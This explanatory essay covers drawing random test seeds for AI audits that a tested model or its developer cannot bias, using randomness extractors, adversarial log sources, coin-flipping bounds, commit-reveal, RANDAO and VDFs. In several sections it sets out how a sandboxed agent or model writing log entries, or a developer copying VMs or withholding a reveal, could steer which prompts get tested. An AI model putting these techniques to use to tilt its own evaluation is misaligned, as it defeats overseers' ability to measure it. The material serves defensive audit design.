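As an improvement, Dodis and colleagues proposed a generator that uses a seeded extractor, whose seed is two random numbers, X and X'. Each input I changes the state S to S × X + I, using a form of arithmetic on fixed-length strings in which division also works. To produce output, the generator multiplies the state by X' and uses the first 128 bits of the result as the key of a cryptographic generator. A variant of the leftover hash lemma shows that this key is nearly uniform once the inputs have enough min-entropy, which is 449 bits at the lowest security level they considered.

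As with any seeded extractor, the inputs must not depend on the seed, which here consists of X and X'. Someone who knows both numbers and the state can choose any key and solve the equations for the input that produces it, without any search. Bernstein credits Thomas Biege with showing in 2006 that a malicious source can fully control the output of a linear hash function, but can control only as many bits of a cryptographic hash as it can set by trial and error. An evaluator who fears an informed contributor should therefore prefer the cryptographic hash.

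It is difficult to keep an extractor's seed from the agent if both are on the same machine. Donenfeld rejected a seeded extractor for Linux because the kernel would need a random secret as the seed before it could generate random secrets. Even if the agent never reads the seed, it may see earlier outputs that depend on the seed and adapt its later contributions.

Yevgeniy Dodis, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Daniel Wichs studied this last problem under the name *extractor-dependent sources*. Their source can run the extractor on inputs of its choice, without seeing the seed, before it supplies its own input. That input must still have enough min-entropy and differ from every input the source has tried. They prove that a sufficiently strong pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) then works as an extractor, as long as the source doesn't leak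 other information about its input.

The ban on inputs that the source has already tried rules out Bernstein's attack. An evaluator can enforce the ban by adding a non-repeating number to each input, such as a count of the draws so far. An agent may have seen the results of earlier draws, but none of those draws can have used the same input.

Coretti and colleagues don't use a seed. They treat the hash function as ideal, meaning it behaves like a random function that everyone, including the source, can evaluate. To get around the limit on deterministic functions, they require the source to have enough min-entropy even for someone who knows every hash evaluation it made. If a contributor tries 1,024 values and submits one, that input has at most 10 bits of min-entropy by this measure. The guarantee therefore holds only if enough randomness comes from inputs the contributor doesn't know.

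Linux bases its current design on this work, but Donenfeld's claim that hashing in the processor's random numbers never hurts is stronger than the theory supports. He argues that a malicious processor would have to find an input that gives a chosen hash, which is infeasible. That is true for choosing all 256 bits, but a processor with access to the entropy pool's contents could fix 20 bits in about a million tries.

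### What a sandboxed agent could do in practice

In Linux, the processor contributes last, because the kernel reads the processor's random numbers just before making each key. The Linux developer Theodore Ts'o thought it possible that the random number circuit in Intel's chips was malicious. But he argued (Ts'o 2014, *Entropy Attacks!*) that if the processor also secretly read memory, at least 10 to 100 times as many engineers could discover it, and any of them might expose it.

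A sandboxed agent has even less chance of becoming an informed contributor. Ordinary programs can't read the entropy pool or the numbers the kernel gets from the processor. An agent that took control of the kernel could read both, but it could then replace the harness's seed, so it wouldn't need to grind the hash. Grinding is a realistic threat mainly when a harness makes its own seed from data the agent can read and add to.

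Copied virtual machines are a more practical danger. Evaluators often run agents in virtual machines started from a saved snapshot, and two machines started from the same snapshot begin with identical entropy pools and generator keys. Before Linux 5.18, they could produce the same random numbers for up to five minutes, so an agent in one copy might have learned the seed that the harness would use in another. Newer kernels can receive a unique identifier from the software that runs the virtual machine, and they make a new key as soon as that identifier changes.

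This protection depends on the software that runs the virtual machine. *linux-rng, branch master*, a development log for the Linux kernel, includes an August 2026 fix for a crash that could occur when Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, restored a snapshot taken before the relevant driver had started. The fix came from a developer at Manus, a company that makes AI agents. According to another entry, a malicious host may copy a machine without notifying it. A model developer who hosts the evaluation could therefore copy the machine just before the draw and let the copies run, without any knowledge of the entropy pool. The developer learns the test in advance if the copies all draw the same seed, and can keep the copy with the easiest test if the seeds differ.

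The evaluator can remove all these threats by drawing the seed on a separate machine that the agent and its developer can't access. As with any test seed, the evaluator should draw it after submission, and the test generator should run on the separate machine too. Nothing the agent writes to its own entropy pool can then affect the seed, and copying the agent's machine doesn't reveal it. The evaluator can also safely use randomness from the agent's machine by hashing it together with 256 secret bits from the separate machine, because the agent can't test candidate values without knowing those bits.

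The separate machine must have collected enough randomness before the draw, and it shouldn't run from a snapshot that anyone else has. For the operating system, the evaluator can consult a 2025 overview from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that checks the random number generators in Linux kernels against BSI's requirements, under assumptions about configuration and hardware. The program that makes the draw should be short enough for a person to read in full, especially if a model helped write the rest of the harness.

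## A seed taken from a log in which the model writes some entries

When an evaluator draws a seed on a private machine, outsiders have to trust that the evaluator didn't try several seeds and keep the one it liked. The evaluator can avoid this by computing the seed for the next round of tests from the log of the last round, using a rule it published beforehand. Anyone with the log can then repeat the calculation. But the tested model writes part of the log, so it could influence the seed.

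Suppose the log has L entries, each with n bits. At least g entries come from honest writers, such as other services or an outside auditor, and contain fresh random bits. The model writes each of the others after reading all earlier entries. The evaluator knows g but not which entries are honest. Theorists call this an *online non-oblivious symbol-fixing source*. "Online" means that the model can't see future entries, "non-oblivious" that its entries can depend on earlier ones, and "symbol-fixing" that it sets whole blocks of bits. Unlike a Santha-Vazirani adversary, which can slightly bias every bit, this one controls some entries completely and cannot affect the others. The theory also sets no limit on its computing time.

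### What the model has seen when it writes

A weaker adversary, called *oblivious*, must choose its entries without seeing any honest ones. The evaluator can then XOR all the entries (add them bit by bit), because one honest entry makes the result uniform, as with independent sources.

Against an online adversary, XOR fails if the model writes the last entry. The model can XOR all the earlier entries with any target seed and write the result as its own entry, which makes the final XOR equal that seed even if the other 10,000 entries are honest. An honest last entry makes the XOR perfectly uniform even if the model wrote all the others, so XOR would be enough for an evaluator who could guarantee one. However, whoever writes that entry could choose the seed, so outsiders would again have to trust one party.

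The strongest adversary sees every honest entry, even those later in the log, before it writes any of its own. The log is then a non-oblivious source without the "online" restriction. This is the case when everyone is supposed to submit at the same time but the model submits late.

### Majority voting

Majority voting gives the last writer only partial control. Suppose each entry is a single bit, and the output is whichever value occurs more often among 10,001 entries. The model writes the last 10, and the other 9,991 are fair coin tosses.

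The output is 1 if at least 5,001 entries are 1. The model's bits decide the outcome when the honest entries contain between 4,991 and 5,000 ones. The number of honest ones averages 4,995.5 with a standard deviation of about 50, so each of these ten values has a probability of about 0.8%, and the model decides the outcome in about 8% of cases. It can therefore produce a chosen output 54% of the time. If that output is 1, the model does just as well by writing ten 1s anywhere in the log without reading the other entries, because an extra 1 never makes an output of 0 more likely.

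This protection weakens quickly as the model writes more entries. If the model writes 100 of the 10,001 bits, it decides the outcome in about 68% of cases and gets the outcome it prefers in 84%. In general, a coalition can control a majority vote of L bits by writing only a small multiple of √L of them.

### Limits on every rule

Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial began studying such rules in the 1980s, under the name "collective coin flipping". They defined the *influence* of a coalition towards an output as the increase in that output's probability when the coalition chooses its bits after seeing all the others. In the majority example, the ten bits have an influence of 4 percentage points towards 1. Ben-Or and Linial proved that under any rule for a single output bit, some coalition of b writers can give one of the outputs a probability of at least 1/2 + b/(2L). For 10 writers out of 10,001,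 this bound is 50.05%, which leaves room for better rules than majority voting.

One example is a rule called *tribes*, which divides 7,100 bits into 710 groups of ten and outputs 1 if at least one group is all 1s. This happens in almost exactly half of all cases. A single bit affects the output only if the other nine in its group are 1s and no other group is all 1s, which has a probability of about 0.1%. In a majority vote with the same number of bits, the probability would be almost 1%. But writers who together control all ten bits of a group can force the output to be 1 every time, so a rule that resists any one writer can still fail against a small coalition.

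Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that no rule for single-bit entries avoids this problem entirely. If the output is balanced, some bit has an influence of at least a constant times (log L)/L. Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai note in *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (2024) that tribes matches this limit up to the constant. If changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, one can build a coalition by fixing the most influential bit at 1, finding the most influential bit of the remaining rule, and repeating. Each step raises the probability of 1 by half the bit's influence, so on the order of L/log L bits are enough to force the output almost every time. Miklós Ajtai and Linial found a rule that withstands coalitions on the order of L/(log L)² bits, and later researchers made it explicit.

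Entries with many bits behave differently. In 1992 Jean Bourgain and four co-authors, including Kahn, Kalai and Linial, extended the theorem on single writers to such entries and also stated that a small coalition can force either output. Ehud Friedgut later noticed that one of the paper's own examples contradicts the claim about coalitions.

Suppose 1,000 log entries each contain a number from 0 to 999, and the evaluator skips the next audit only if no entry is 0. If all the entries are random, the chance of skipping is 36.8%. A model that writes ten of them can raise this only to 37.1%, because the other 990 entries must still be nonzero. The model can force an audit by writing a 0, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

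Friedgut conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) proved this for coalitions of the order of L/√(log L), however long the entries are. Weeks later, *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) reduced the size to the order of L/(e log L), where e is the coalition's chance of failure. OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra produced that proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to try. An evaluator therefore can't protect both outputs against coalitions this large, but it can choose a rule that lets the model force only the harmless output.

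These results concern a single output bit. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) covers a seed of m bits computed from L single-bit entries. When m is at least (log L)², the paper gives an explicit rule that withstands on the order of L/m bad writers, and proves that no rule withstands more than a constant multiple of L/m. With 2,000 entries and a 128-bit seed, L/m is about 16.

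### Online influence

All these limits except Ben-Or and Linial's involve the strongest adversary, which sees every honest entry before it writes. *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* introduces *online influence* to study a model that can't see future entries. With the earlier bits fixed and all later bits still random, the chance of output 1 may differ depending on whether the current bit is 1 or 0. A bit's online influence is the average size of this difference over all possible series of earlier bits.

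Online influence differs from ordinary influence for XOR. Every bit has an ordinary influence of 1, because flipping any bit flips the output. The online influence is 1 for the last bit and 0 for all the others, because a later random bit leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the model wrote. For majority voting the two measures agree, and with 10,001 bits each bit has an influence of about 0.8%.

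Some rules give every bit very little online influence. In the address function, the first 13 bits form a number that selects one of the next 8,192 bits as the output. The address bits have no online influence, because they only choose between bits that are still random. Each of the other bits has an influence of 1/8,192. With long entries, the same idea protects against a model that writes exactly one entry. The first entry selects one of the others as the seed, and the error is at most 1/(L - 1). But a model that writes the whole address and one later entry can select its own entry and control the output completely.

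The average online influence of a balanced rule is always at least 1/L. The paper uses this to derive a limit on extraction from single-bit entries. For any error e below one third, a model that writes a share of 3e of the bits can bias every balanced rule by at least e. A model that writes 3% of the bits can therefore always produce a bias of one percentage point. In 2020, Divesh Aggarwal and co-authors already showed that extraction from long entries is also impossible when the model writes a constant share of them.

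If the model writes a smaller share, explicit extractors exist:

- **Single-bit entries.** If the model writes at most L/(c log L) bits, the evaluator can extract one bit with an error of 1%. The constant c is large and unspecified.
- **Entries of at least log L bits.** If the model writes at most L/(c log* L) entries, the evaluator can extract n bits with the same error. The function log* counts how often one must take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any log that could exist.

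Both methods divide the log into rounds and use the entries in the early rounds as votes to elect a position in the last round. The entry at that position becomes the output. The model is unlikely to have written that entry, and if it didn't, the entry is uniformly random.

In an audit, an error of 1% can add one percentage point to the 0.6% chance that a sample of 100 prompts misses every failure, and testing more prompts doesn't reduce the error.

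### Condensing when extraction fails

A condenser leaves a deficit in the seed, but it can tolerate a much larger share of bad entries. In work that began in 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a sharp threshold at one half. If more than half of the entries are honest, some rules produce a seed with nearly full min-entropy. Otherwise, the min-entropy can't exceed about 1/⌊L/g⌋ of the seed's length, where L is the number of entries, g is the number of honest ones, and the brackets mean rounding down. If 2 of 5 entries are honest, the limit is about one half.

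A log with two entries, one honest and one written by the model, shows why. Take any rule that turns the two entries into a 128-bit seed. If some first entry leaves at most 2^64 possible seeds, a model that writes first can choose that entry, and the seed then has at most 64 bits of min-entropy. Otherwise, whoever writes second can always choose among more than 2^64 seeds. For about 99.97% of first entries, a random set of 2^67 seeds contains at least one of the seeds available to the second writer. A model that writes second can therefore nearly always pick a seed from that set, which limits the min-entropy to about 67 bits.

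The table below lists the main results on condensing when the honest entries are uniformly random. The error e is the part of the distribution that the guarantee doesn't cover, and c is an unspecified constant that differs between rows.

| Honest entries | Bits per entry (n) | What a rule can achieve | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half, with L fixed | Exponentially many in L | n-bit seed with a deficit of the order of log(n/e) | Existence proof |
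| 51% | At least 2^(cL) × log(1/e) | Deficit of at most 2^(cL) × log(1/e) | Explicit |
| 51% | At least ((log L)/e)^c | Deficit of at most ((log L)/e)^c × log n | Explicit |
| 51% | 10,000 | Min-entropy of 99% of the seed's length | Existence proof |
| Half or fewer | Any number | Min-entropy of at most about 1/⌊L/g⌋ of the seed's length | Proven limit |

The first and last rows come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, and the others from *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries*. The restriction to an online adversary is essential because, if the model sees every honest entry before writing, no rule can raise the min-entropy above a share g/L of the seed's length, the same share the raw log already has.

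The existence proof for short entries uses the first half of the log as a flawed source and takes a few bits from each entry in the second half as the seed of a seeded condenser. Since more than half of all entries are honest, each half contains some honest entries. The model controls part of the seed and can adapt it to the first half, but controlling b bits lets it raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2^b. This lowers the min-entropy by at most b bits and multiplies the error by at most 2^b, so the proof starts with a condenser whose error is small enough to remain acceptable after the increase.

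### The cost in prompts

An audit can often use a condensed seed, because the deficit has a fixed size and the evaluator can use the 2^D bound to calculate how many extra prompts will offset it. Suppose the log has 101 entries of 256 bits each, at least 91 of them honest, and the evaluator accepts an additional error of one in a million. If the evaluator used the raw log as a seed, the ten bad entries would create a deficit of 2,560 bits. Offsetting that deficit at 0.074 bits per prompt would take about 34,600 extra prompts.

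The formula in *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* gives an output of about 5,300 bits, with a deficit of 142 bits plus a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The evaluator can keep the first 512 bits as the seed without increasing the deficit. If the model fails on 5% of the pool, and leaving the constant aside, offsetting the deficit requires about 1,920 extra prompts. A sample of 2,020 prompts then keeps the chance of missing every failure at about 0.6%.

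For a log of this size, majority voting does even better. The evaluator takes 128 bits from each entry and sets each bit of the seed by majority vote across the entries. If the model writes ten of the 101 entries, it can give each bit a chosen value with a probability of about 85%, so no seed has a probability above 0.85^128. The deficit is about 99 bits, which requires about 1,330 extra prompts. But if the model writes 30 entries, majority voting leaves almost no min-entropy, while the condenser still works with a deficit of about 340 bits.

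*Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* also cites a limit that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Linial proved for every rule of this kind. If an event has probability p without interference, some coalition that writes a share s of the entries can raise it to at least p^(1-s). If the model writes 10 of 101 entries, the evaluator therefore needs at least 111 prompts to get the protection that 100 would give without interference.

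The evaluator can reach this limit without condensing anything by using each entry to select separate prompts and testing all of them. The model's entries can add harmless prompts to the sample, but they can't remove those selected using honest entries. With one prompt per entry, the probability that all 91 prompts from honest entries miss the failures is 0.95^91, or 0.9%. With two per entry, the evaluator tests 202 prompts and the probability falls below 0.01%.

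This method works even if the model wrote most of the log entries, as long as enough entries are random. It suits an evaluator who wants to find at least one failure, but the failure rate in the sample would be misleading because the model chose some of the prompts. The method also doesn't help if the test needs a single seed, for instance to generate a simulated environment.

### From the theorems to a real log

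The explicit condensers are not yet practical. For 101 entries and an error of 0.1%, (log L)/e is about 6,700. Even if the constant c in the table's third row were only 1, the deficit could reach about 85,000 bits and require more than a million extra prompts. The existence proofs give better bounds, but they show only that a suitable function exists, for example by choosing one at random. A table of such a function for 101 entries of 256 bits would need 2^25,856 rows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did construct an explicit condenser for a log of three entries, two of them honest.

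Real log entries also contain less randomness than the theorems in the table assume. A timestamp or an error message may have only a few unpredictable bits. *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* cleans such entries by combining each one with a short window of earlier entries in a two-source extractor. This method requires the honest entries to be independent of one another and of everything the model wrote. Entries in an agent's log often don't meet this requirement, because the agent chooses the command and may be able to predict the result. Goodman and colleagues proved that if each entry is only guaranteed a certain min-entropy given the earlier ones, a condenser's output can have about as large an entropy deficit as a single entry. The evaluator can largely avoid the problem by having each honest writer add a fresh random number to its entries.

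The evaluator must also justify its value for g. If 60 of 100 entries are honest, a model that writes 30 more lowers the honest share to 46%, below the threshold for condensing. A model that can forge another service's entries can also lower the share without lengthening the log. The evaluator should therefore give each writer a fixed number of places in the log and require signatures. It should also decide in advance when the log closes, because a model that can choose when to close it can wait for a favorable seed.

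Most evaluators would do better to apply a cryptographic hash to the whole log. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) points out that a hash can't guarantee uniform bits against a malicious source, but works as a condenser with a small loss. The loss comes from grinding, as with an operating system's entropy pool, so the evaluator again needs 429 extra prompts for an hour's search at a million hashes a second.

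If the evaluator hashes the log to get the seed, one honest entry with 256 random bits is enough, even if the model writes all the others. The model can't start testing seeds until it has seen that entry. This guarantee depends on a strong hash and a limit on the model's computing time, assumptions that the theorems on condensers don't need. The evaluator can leave the model less time to search by asking an honest writer to add an entry just before the log closes.

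## Joint draws in which the last party can withhold its share

Having an honest writer add the final log entry protects a seed only if both sides trust that writer. If the evaluator and the developer trust only themselves, each can contribute a random number, and they can use the sum to select the prompts. The sum is random if at least one of them is honest, but whoever reveals their number last learns the sum first and can stop the draw by withholding that number.

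### Commit, then reveal

Suppose the evaluator picks 417 and the developer 806, both from the numbers 0 to 999. They add the two, drop the thousands and use 223 as the seed. If the evaluator simply announced 417, the developer could choose the seed, like a model that writes the last entry of a log. The parties therefore commit before they reveal:

1. They fix the pool, the rule that turns a seed into prompts, and a deadline.
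2. Each party picks a number, combines it with its own name and a long secret random value, and publishes the hash.
3. Once both hashes are public, each party reveals its number and secret value, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. The sum seeds a cryptographic generator, which picks the prompts.

Without the secret value, the developer could hash all 1,000 possible numbers and see which one matched the evaluator's hash. Without the names, it could publish a copy of the evaluator's hash and later repeat the evaluator's reveal. The two numbers would then be equal, and if the parties combined them with XOR, the seed would always be zero, which the developer would know in advance. A real draw would use 256-bit numbers.

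The third step is the weak point because someone has to reveal first. If the evaluator goes first, the developer knows both numbers, so it can work out the 100 prompts and try its model on them before deciding whether to reveal its own number. Agreeing to reveal at the same moment doesn't help, since a party can wait for the other's message and blame the delay on the network.

How much the developer gains by refusing to reveal its number depends on what the evaluator does next. If the evaluator continues with its own number alone, the developer can choose between two samples, which gives it one bit of influence. This raises the chance of missing every failure from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the evaluator needs 14 extra prompts to offset it. If the evaluator instead restarts the draw after each refusal and tolerates nine refusals, the chance rises to 5.8%. An evaluator who reveals last has the same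 power and could use it to get a harder test.

### Cleve's bound

More rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but can't eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for two parties who want to agree on one random bit:

**If the parties exchange messages for r rounds and their outputs agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, one of them can bias the other's output by at least ε/(4r + 1).**

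In each round, each party sends one message. The bias is how far the probability of a result lies from 1/2. If honest parties always agree on the result, an attacker can cause a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2) in a protocol with r rounds. That is 5.6 percentage points for two rounds, one to commit and one to reveal, and about 0.12 percentage points for 100 rounds. Cryptography can't remove this bias, because the attacker follows the protocol honestly and only chooses when to stop.

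The proof relies on an honest party having to output a bit even if the other side stops, so at every point each party has a default output, the bit it would give if it heard nothing more. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent, so they agree half the time unless one of them is already biased. At the end, they agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Each of the 2r messages updates the recipient's default, so the increases in agreement add up to at least ε.

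Suppose party A is about to send a message. If it stops before sending, B outputs its old default. If it stops just after sending, B outputs its new one. To bias B's output toward 1, A sends the message when its own default is 1 and stops before sending when its default is 0. To bias the output toward 0, A sends when its default is 0 and stops before sending when its default is 1. The sum of the biases from these two strategies equals the amount by which the message increases agreement. Across all messages there are 4r such strategies. One more, stopping at the start, covers the case in which a default was biased from the beginning. The 4r + 1 biases add up to at least ε, so at least one is ε/(4r + 1) or more.

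In simple commit-and-reveal, the developer's reveal alone raises the chance that the evaluator's default matches the result from 1/2 to 1. Once the evaluator has revealed, the developer knows the result, but the evaluator's default is still unrelated to it. By withholding its reveal when the result is unfavorable, the developer can bias the bit by 25 percentage points in either direction and get the result it wants 75% of the time.

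Cleve also described a protocol in which the parties make r tosses one after another and take the majority. If one party stops, the other makes the remaining tosses alone. Stopping shifts the count by at most one, which rarely changes the majority, so the bias is of the order of 1/√r. More than twenty years later, cryptographers found a protocol with a bias of the order of 1/r, which matches Cleve's bound up to a constant.

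An audit can make up for a single refusal with 14 extra prompts, so the bias described by the theorem matters less there than when a coin toss decides between two likely outcomes.

### What Ethereum's proposers can do

The Ethereum blockchain makes such a joint draw every 6.4 minutes, among participants who need not know one another. It divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. The protocol assigns each slot to a validator, a participant that has locked up at least 32 ether as a stake, and that validator may propose the next block.

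A block's proposer signs the current epoch number with its private key. The protocol hashes the signature and XORs the hash into a running value called RANDAO. The value at the end of the epoch determines who proposes blocks in the epoch after next. Each key allows only one valid signature per epoch, so the key commits the proposer to its contribution. The proposer can still withhold its block, but it then loses the reward, and RANDAO stays the same.

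Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, give the example of an attacker assigned the last two slots of an epoch. Once the slot before them has passed, the attacker can calculate RANDAO's final value for each of its four options: propose both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. With the last k slots, it can choose among 2^k values. An attacker with 20% of the stake gets the last slot in 20% of epochs, at least the last two in 4%, and at least the last three in 0.8%.

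Alpturer and Weinberg calculated the best strategy for an attacker who wants to propose as many blocks as possible. The attacker must weigh each block it gives up against extra blocks in a later epoch and a better chance of controlling that epoch's last slots too. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the method to unequal rewards. One of its models pays a bonus of ten blocks' rewards for five or more consecutive blocks, because controlling several blocks in a row may let an attacker manipulate a price that other programs rely on.

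| Share of stake | Share of slots with the best strategy | Gain over honest behaviour, equal rewards | Gain with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% | 10.3–10.6% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 5.6% | 13.6–15.2% |

The bonus is illustrative. Alpturer and colleagues note that systematic profits from consecutive blocks are currently weak on Ethereum. Longer epochs reduced the gain in every reward model they tested.

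These averages understate the danger to an audit, where the attacker cares about one draw and may be willing to lose a few blocks to influence it. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, studied an attacker who wants to propose the block in one particular slot. The attacker starts several epochs earlier and keeps choosing outcomes that give it useful slots in later epochs. It can also *fork out* an honest block by getting the network to continue on a branch that omits the block and its contribution. According to the researchers' summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, an attacker with 28% of the stake, as much as the largest staking pool then had, gets the chosen slot 65% of the time, and one with 33% gets it 99.5% of the time.

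The attacker with 28% of the stake can choose among 24 outcomes on average. If an evaluator announced that RANDAO's value at a certain time would select 100 prompts, a similar attacker could raise the chance of a clean sample from 0.6% to as much as 14%. Drawing another 62 prompts would bring the chance back down to about 0.6%. A developer without that stake could instead bribe the proposers of the last slots. Researchers have already designed contracts for auctioning such influence.

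Alpturer and Weinberg found no sign of routine manipulation. Over about 125,000 epochs (18 months), validators missed 0.95% of slots, and the rate did not rise noticeably at the end of epochs. These figures are weak evidence against a single attack, because Tapolcai and colleagues' attacker gives up only 1.1 slots on average, and a few missed slots over several epochs look like ordinary network trouble.

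### Making refusal unprofitable

The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a failed audit. The developer then passes only if it reveals its number and the model passes on the resulting sample, so the chance of a clean sample stays at 0.6%. This doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, which concerns protocols where the honest party must still output a fair bit after the other side stops. Here the developer can still force a result by refusing, but that result is always a failed audit.

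Several conditions must hold:

- **The evaluator reveals first.** Otherwise an evaluator who disliked the sample could withhold its own number. If it fails to reveal, the developer shouldn't take the blame.
- **Everyone can see who refused.** Signed messages and a public deadline make this possible. A genuine outage must count as a refusal too, so the developer needs a backup, such as a sealed copy of its number with a notary.
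- **A failure has consequences.** If the developer can simply book another audit, each refusal buys another draw.
- **A refusal costs at least as much as the worst result.** A developer may prefer an unexplained failure to a published transcript of its model helping someone build a weapon. The evaluator can reduce this temptation by testing the model on a fresh sample after a refusal and publishing the results, while the failure stands.

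A financial penalty for refusing, such as a forfeited deposit, is an alternative where a failed audit would be too harsh or nobody has the authority to declare one. Suppose passing is worth $100 million to a developer whose model fails on 5% of the pool. If a refusal leads to a fresh draw that the developer can't foresee, the new sample of 100 prompts has a 0.6% chance of containing no failures. Refusing is then worth about $600,000, and a larger deposit should deter a developer that cares only about money. At a failure rate of 1%, refusing is worth $37 million. If the evaluator instead continues with the number it has already revealed, the developer can check the resulting sample first and refuse only when it contains no failures, so the deposit must exceed the full $100 million.

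On Ethereum, a proposer who withholds a block already loses the block's reward. Alpturer and colleagues tested an additional penalty for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch, which increases for later slots and for multiple misses. Missing only the first of the eight costs 0.14 times a base amount, missing only the last costs 1.125 times, and missing all eight costs nine times. For attackers with 5% to 10% of the stake, a large enough base amount made honest behaviour practically optimal. The base amount had to be larger when the attacker had more stake or the rewards for manipulation were higher. Small validators accidentally miss 1–2% of their slots, but the penalty for an isolated miss early in the window is small. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who profits from outside Ethereum, such as a developer trying to pass an audit.

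### Reconstructing a missing share

The parties can also make refusal pointless by ensuring that others can recover the missing number. In Adi Shamir's method for sharing a secret, the developer makes its number the constant term of a polynomial and gives each trustee one point on it. Suppose the number is 806, and any three of five trustees should be able to recover it. The developer picks two random coefficients, say 5 and 2, and calculates 806 + 5z + 2z² for z from 1 to 5. The first three trustees receive 813, 824 and 839. If the developer refuses to reveal its number, they can calculate 3 × 813 - 3 × 824 + 839 = 806. In practice, the coefficients are large random numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a prime, so that two points reveal nothing about the secret.

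Before anyone reveals a number, the trustees must also check that their points are consistent and match the developer's commitment. Otherwise, the developer could still make its number unrecoverable by handing out bad points. *Verifiable* secret sharing includes such a check.

This method requires most of the trustees to be honest. Three dishonest ones could refuse to help, leaving too few points to recover the number. If the evaluator distributes its points first, the same three could also leak its number before the developer has committed. Cleve extended the theorem to this situation, showing that some bias is unavoidable if half the parties may be dishonest. With an honest majority, standard cryptographic assumptions allow protocols with negligible bias. The evaluator and the developer can't create such a majority by themselves, so they need trustees that neither side controls.

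In the public beacon drand, a group produces each value jointly, so no value depends on a secret held by a single party. *Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes a similar scheme for Ethereum, in which a committee, rather than the proposer, would generate each contribution. An attacker with the last k slots could then choose among k + 1 outcomes instead of 2^k. For five slots, this reduces the attacker's influence from 5 bits to 2.6, and the extra prompts an evaluator needs from 68 to 35.

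### Making the result slow to compute

A *verifiable delay function*, or VDF, keeps the last party from learning the result in time to act on it. Computing the function takes a fixed number of steps that must run in sequence, so extra processors should hardly help, but anyone can check the answer quickly. The parties reveal their numbers as before and use the VDF's output as the seed. If computing it takes longer than the time between the first reveal and the deadline, the last party must decide whether to reveal without knowing which sample it would get. Cleve's attacker fails here because it must calculate its default output before deciding whether to stop, and it doesn't have enough time.

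The best-known VDFs square a number repeatedly and keep the remainder after division by a large number N, the product of two secret primes. For example, ten squarings of 3 with N = 35 give 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can work out that the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 24 steps. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24, so 3^16 gives the same answer after only four squarings. For a large N, nobody knows a shortcut like this that works without the primes.

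Boneh, Bünz and Fisch survey two methods, by Benjamin Wesolowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak, for proving that the result is correct. In Wesolowski's method, the checker picks a random prime, and the prover divides the huge exponent by it and returns the starting number raised to the quotient. The checker then needs little work to verify the result from this value and the remainder. The survey also describes an attack on a natural but incorrect implementation of this proof, which is a good reason for evaluators not to write their own.

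The delay must allow for attackers with faster hardware. *About VDFs*, by Supranational, a company that designed chips for this purpose, suggests that an attacker should be no more than about ten times faster than the public. If parties have one minute to reveal their shares, the delay would then have to exceed ten minutes on public hardware. An audit can usually wait a day, and a delay that long would protect against an attacker up to 1,440 times faster. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) warns that even a VDF that resists parallel computing can fail if buying faster hardware is profitable.

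Ethereum's developers planned to run RANDAO's output through a VDF, but had trouble finding one they could trust. They first chose repeated squaring, which required many participants to generate the modulus N together without anyone learning its prime factors. CoinDesk reported that researchers at ZenGo had found a vulnerability in Diogenes, the protocol for this step. The Ethereum Foundation's cryptographers then switched to MinRoot, a VDF that repeatedly takes roots in modular arithmetic and needs no secret primes. An attacker was supposed to be able to compute MinRoot at most twice as fast as an honest user.

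In three days, a group of cryptanalysts found a way to speed up the root calculation with 2^25 (about 34 million) processors and a very large memory. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues explain in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the same weakness affects two other proposals, Sloth++ and VeeDo. The speedup depends on how quickly the processors can exchange data, and a larger number range could block this particular attack. But Herold and colleagues concluded that cryptographers don't yet know which attacks to look for, and advised against using VDFs in Ethereum for now. A 2026 proposal on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site would prepare RANDAO for quantum computers, but a proposer could still choose to withhold its contribution and lose the block.

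Two institutions can get a similar delay without a VDF by hashing the sum repeatedly for several hours. Checking the result takes as much computation, but if the evaluator publishes the intermediate value for each second, thousands of processors can check the intervals in parallel. An auditor can do this once per test, though it would be impractical for every participant in a blockchain to do it every few minutes. The method needs only an ordinary hash function and no secret setup. It still assumes that no attacker can compute the chain of hashes much faster, which is easier to accept when the delay is hours and the deadline is a minute.

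### Two institutions or an open network

A government institute and an AI company should normally treat a refusal to reveal as a failure, because they know each other's identity, can sign a contract and will probably deal with each other again. The institute reveals its number first, and a notary holds the company's number in case of an outage. They need no deposit, trustees or delay function as long as the company can't escape a failure by going to another auditor.

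This rule works less well if both sides might want to block a result. A company may want to pass, while a competitor that supplies the other number may want it to fail. Whoever reveals last can block an unwelcome outcome, and no way of counting refusals is fair to both. Independent trustees are a better choice, or a slow hash if the parties can't agree on trustees.

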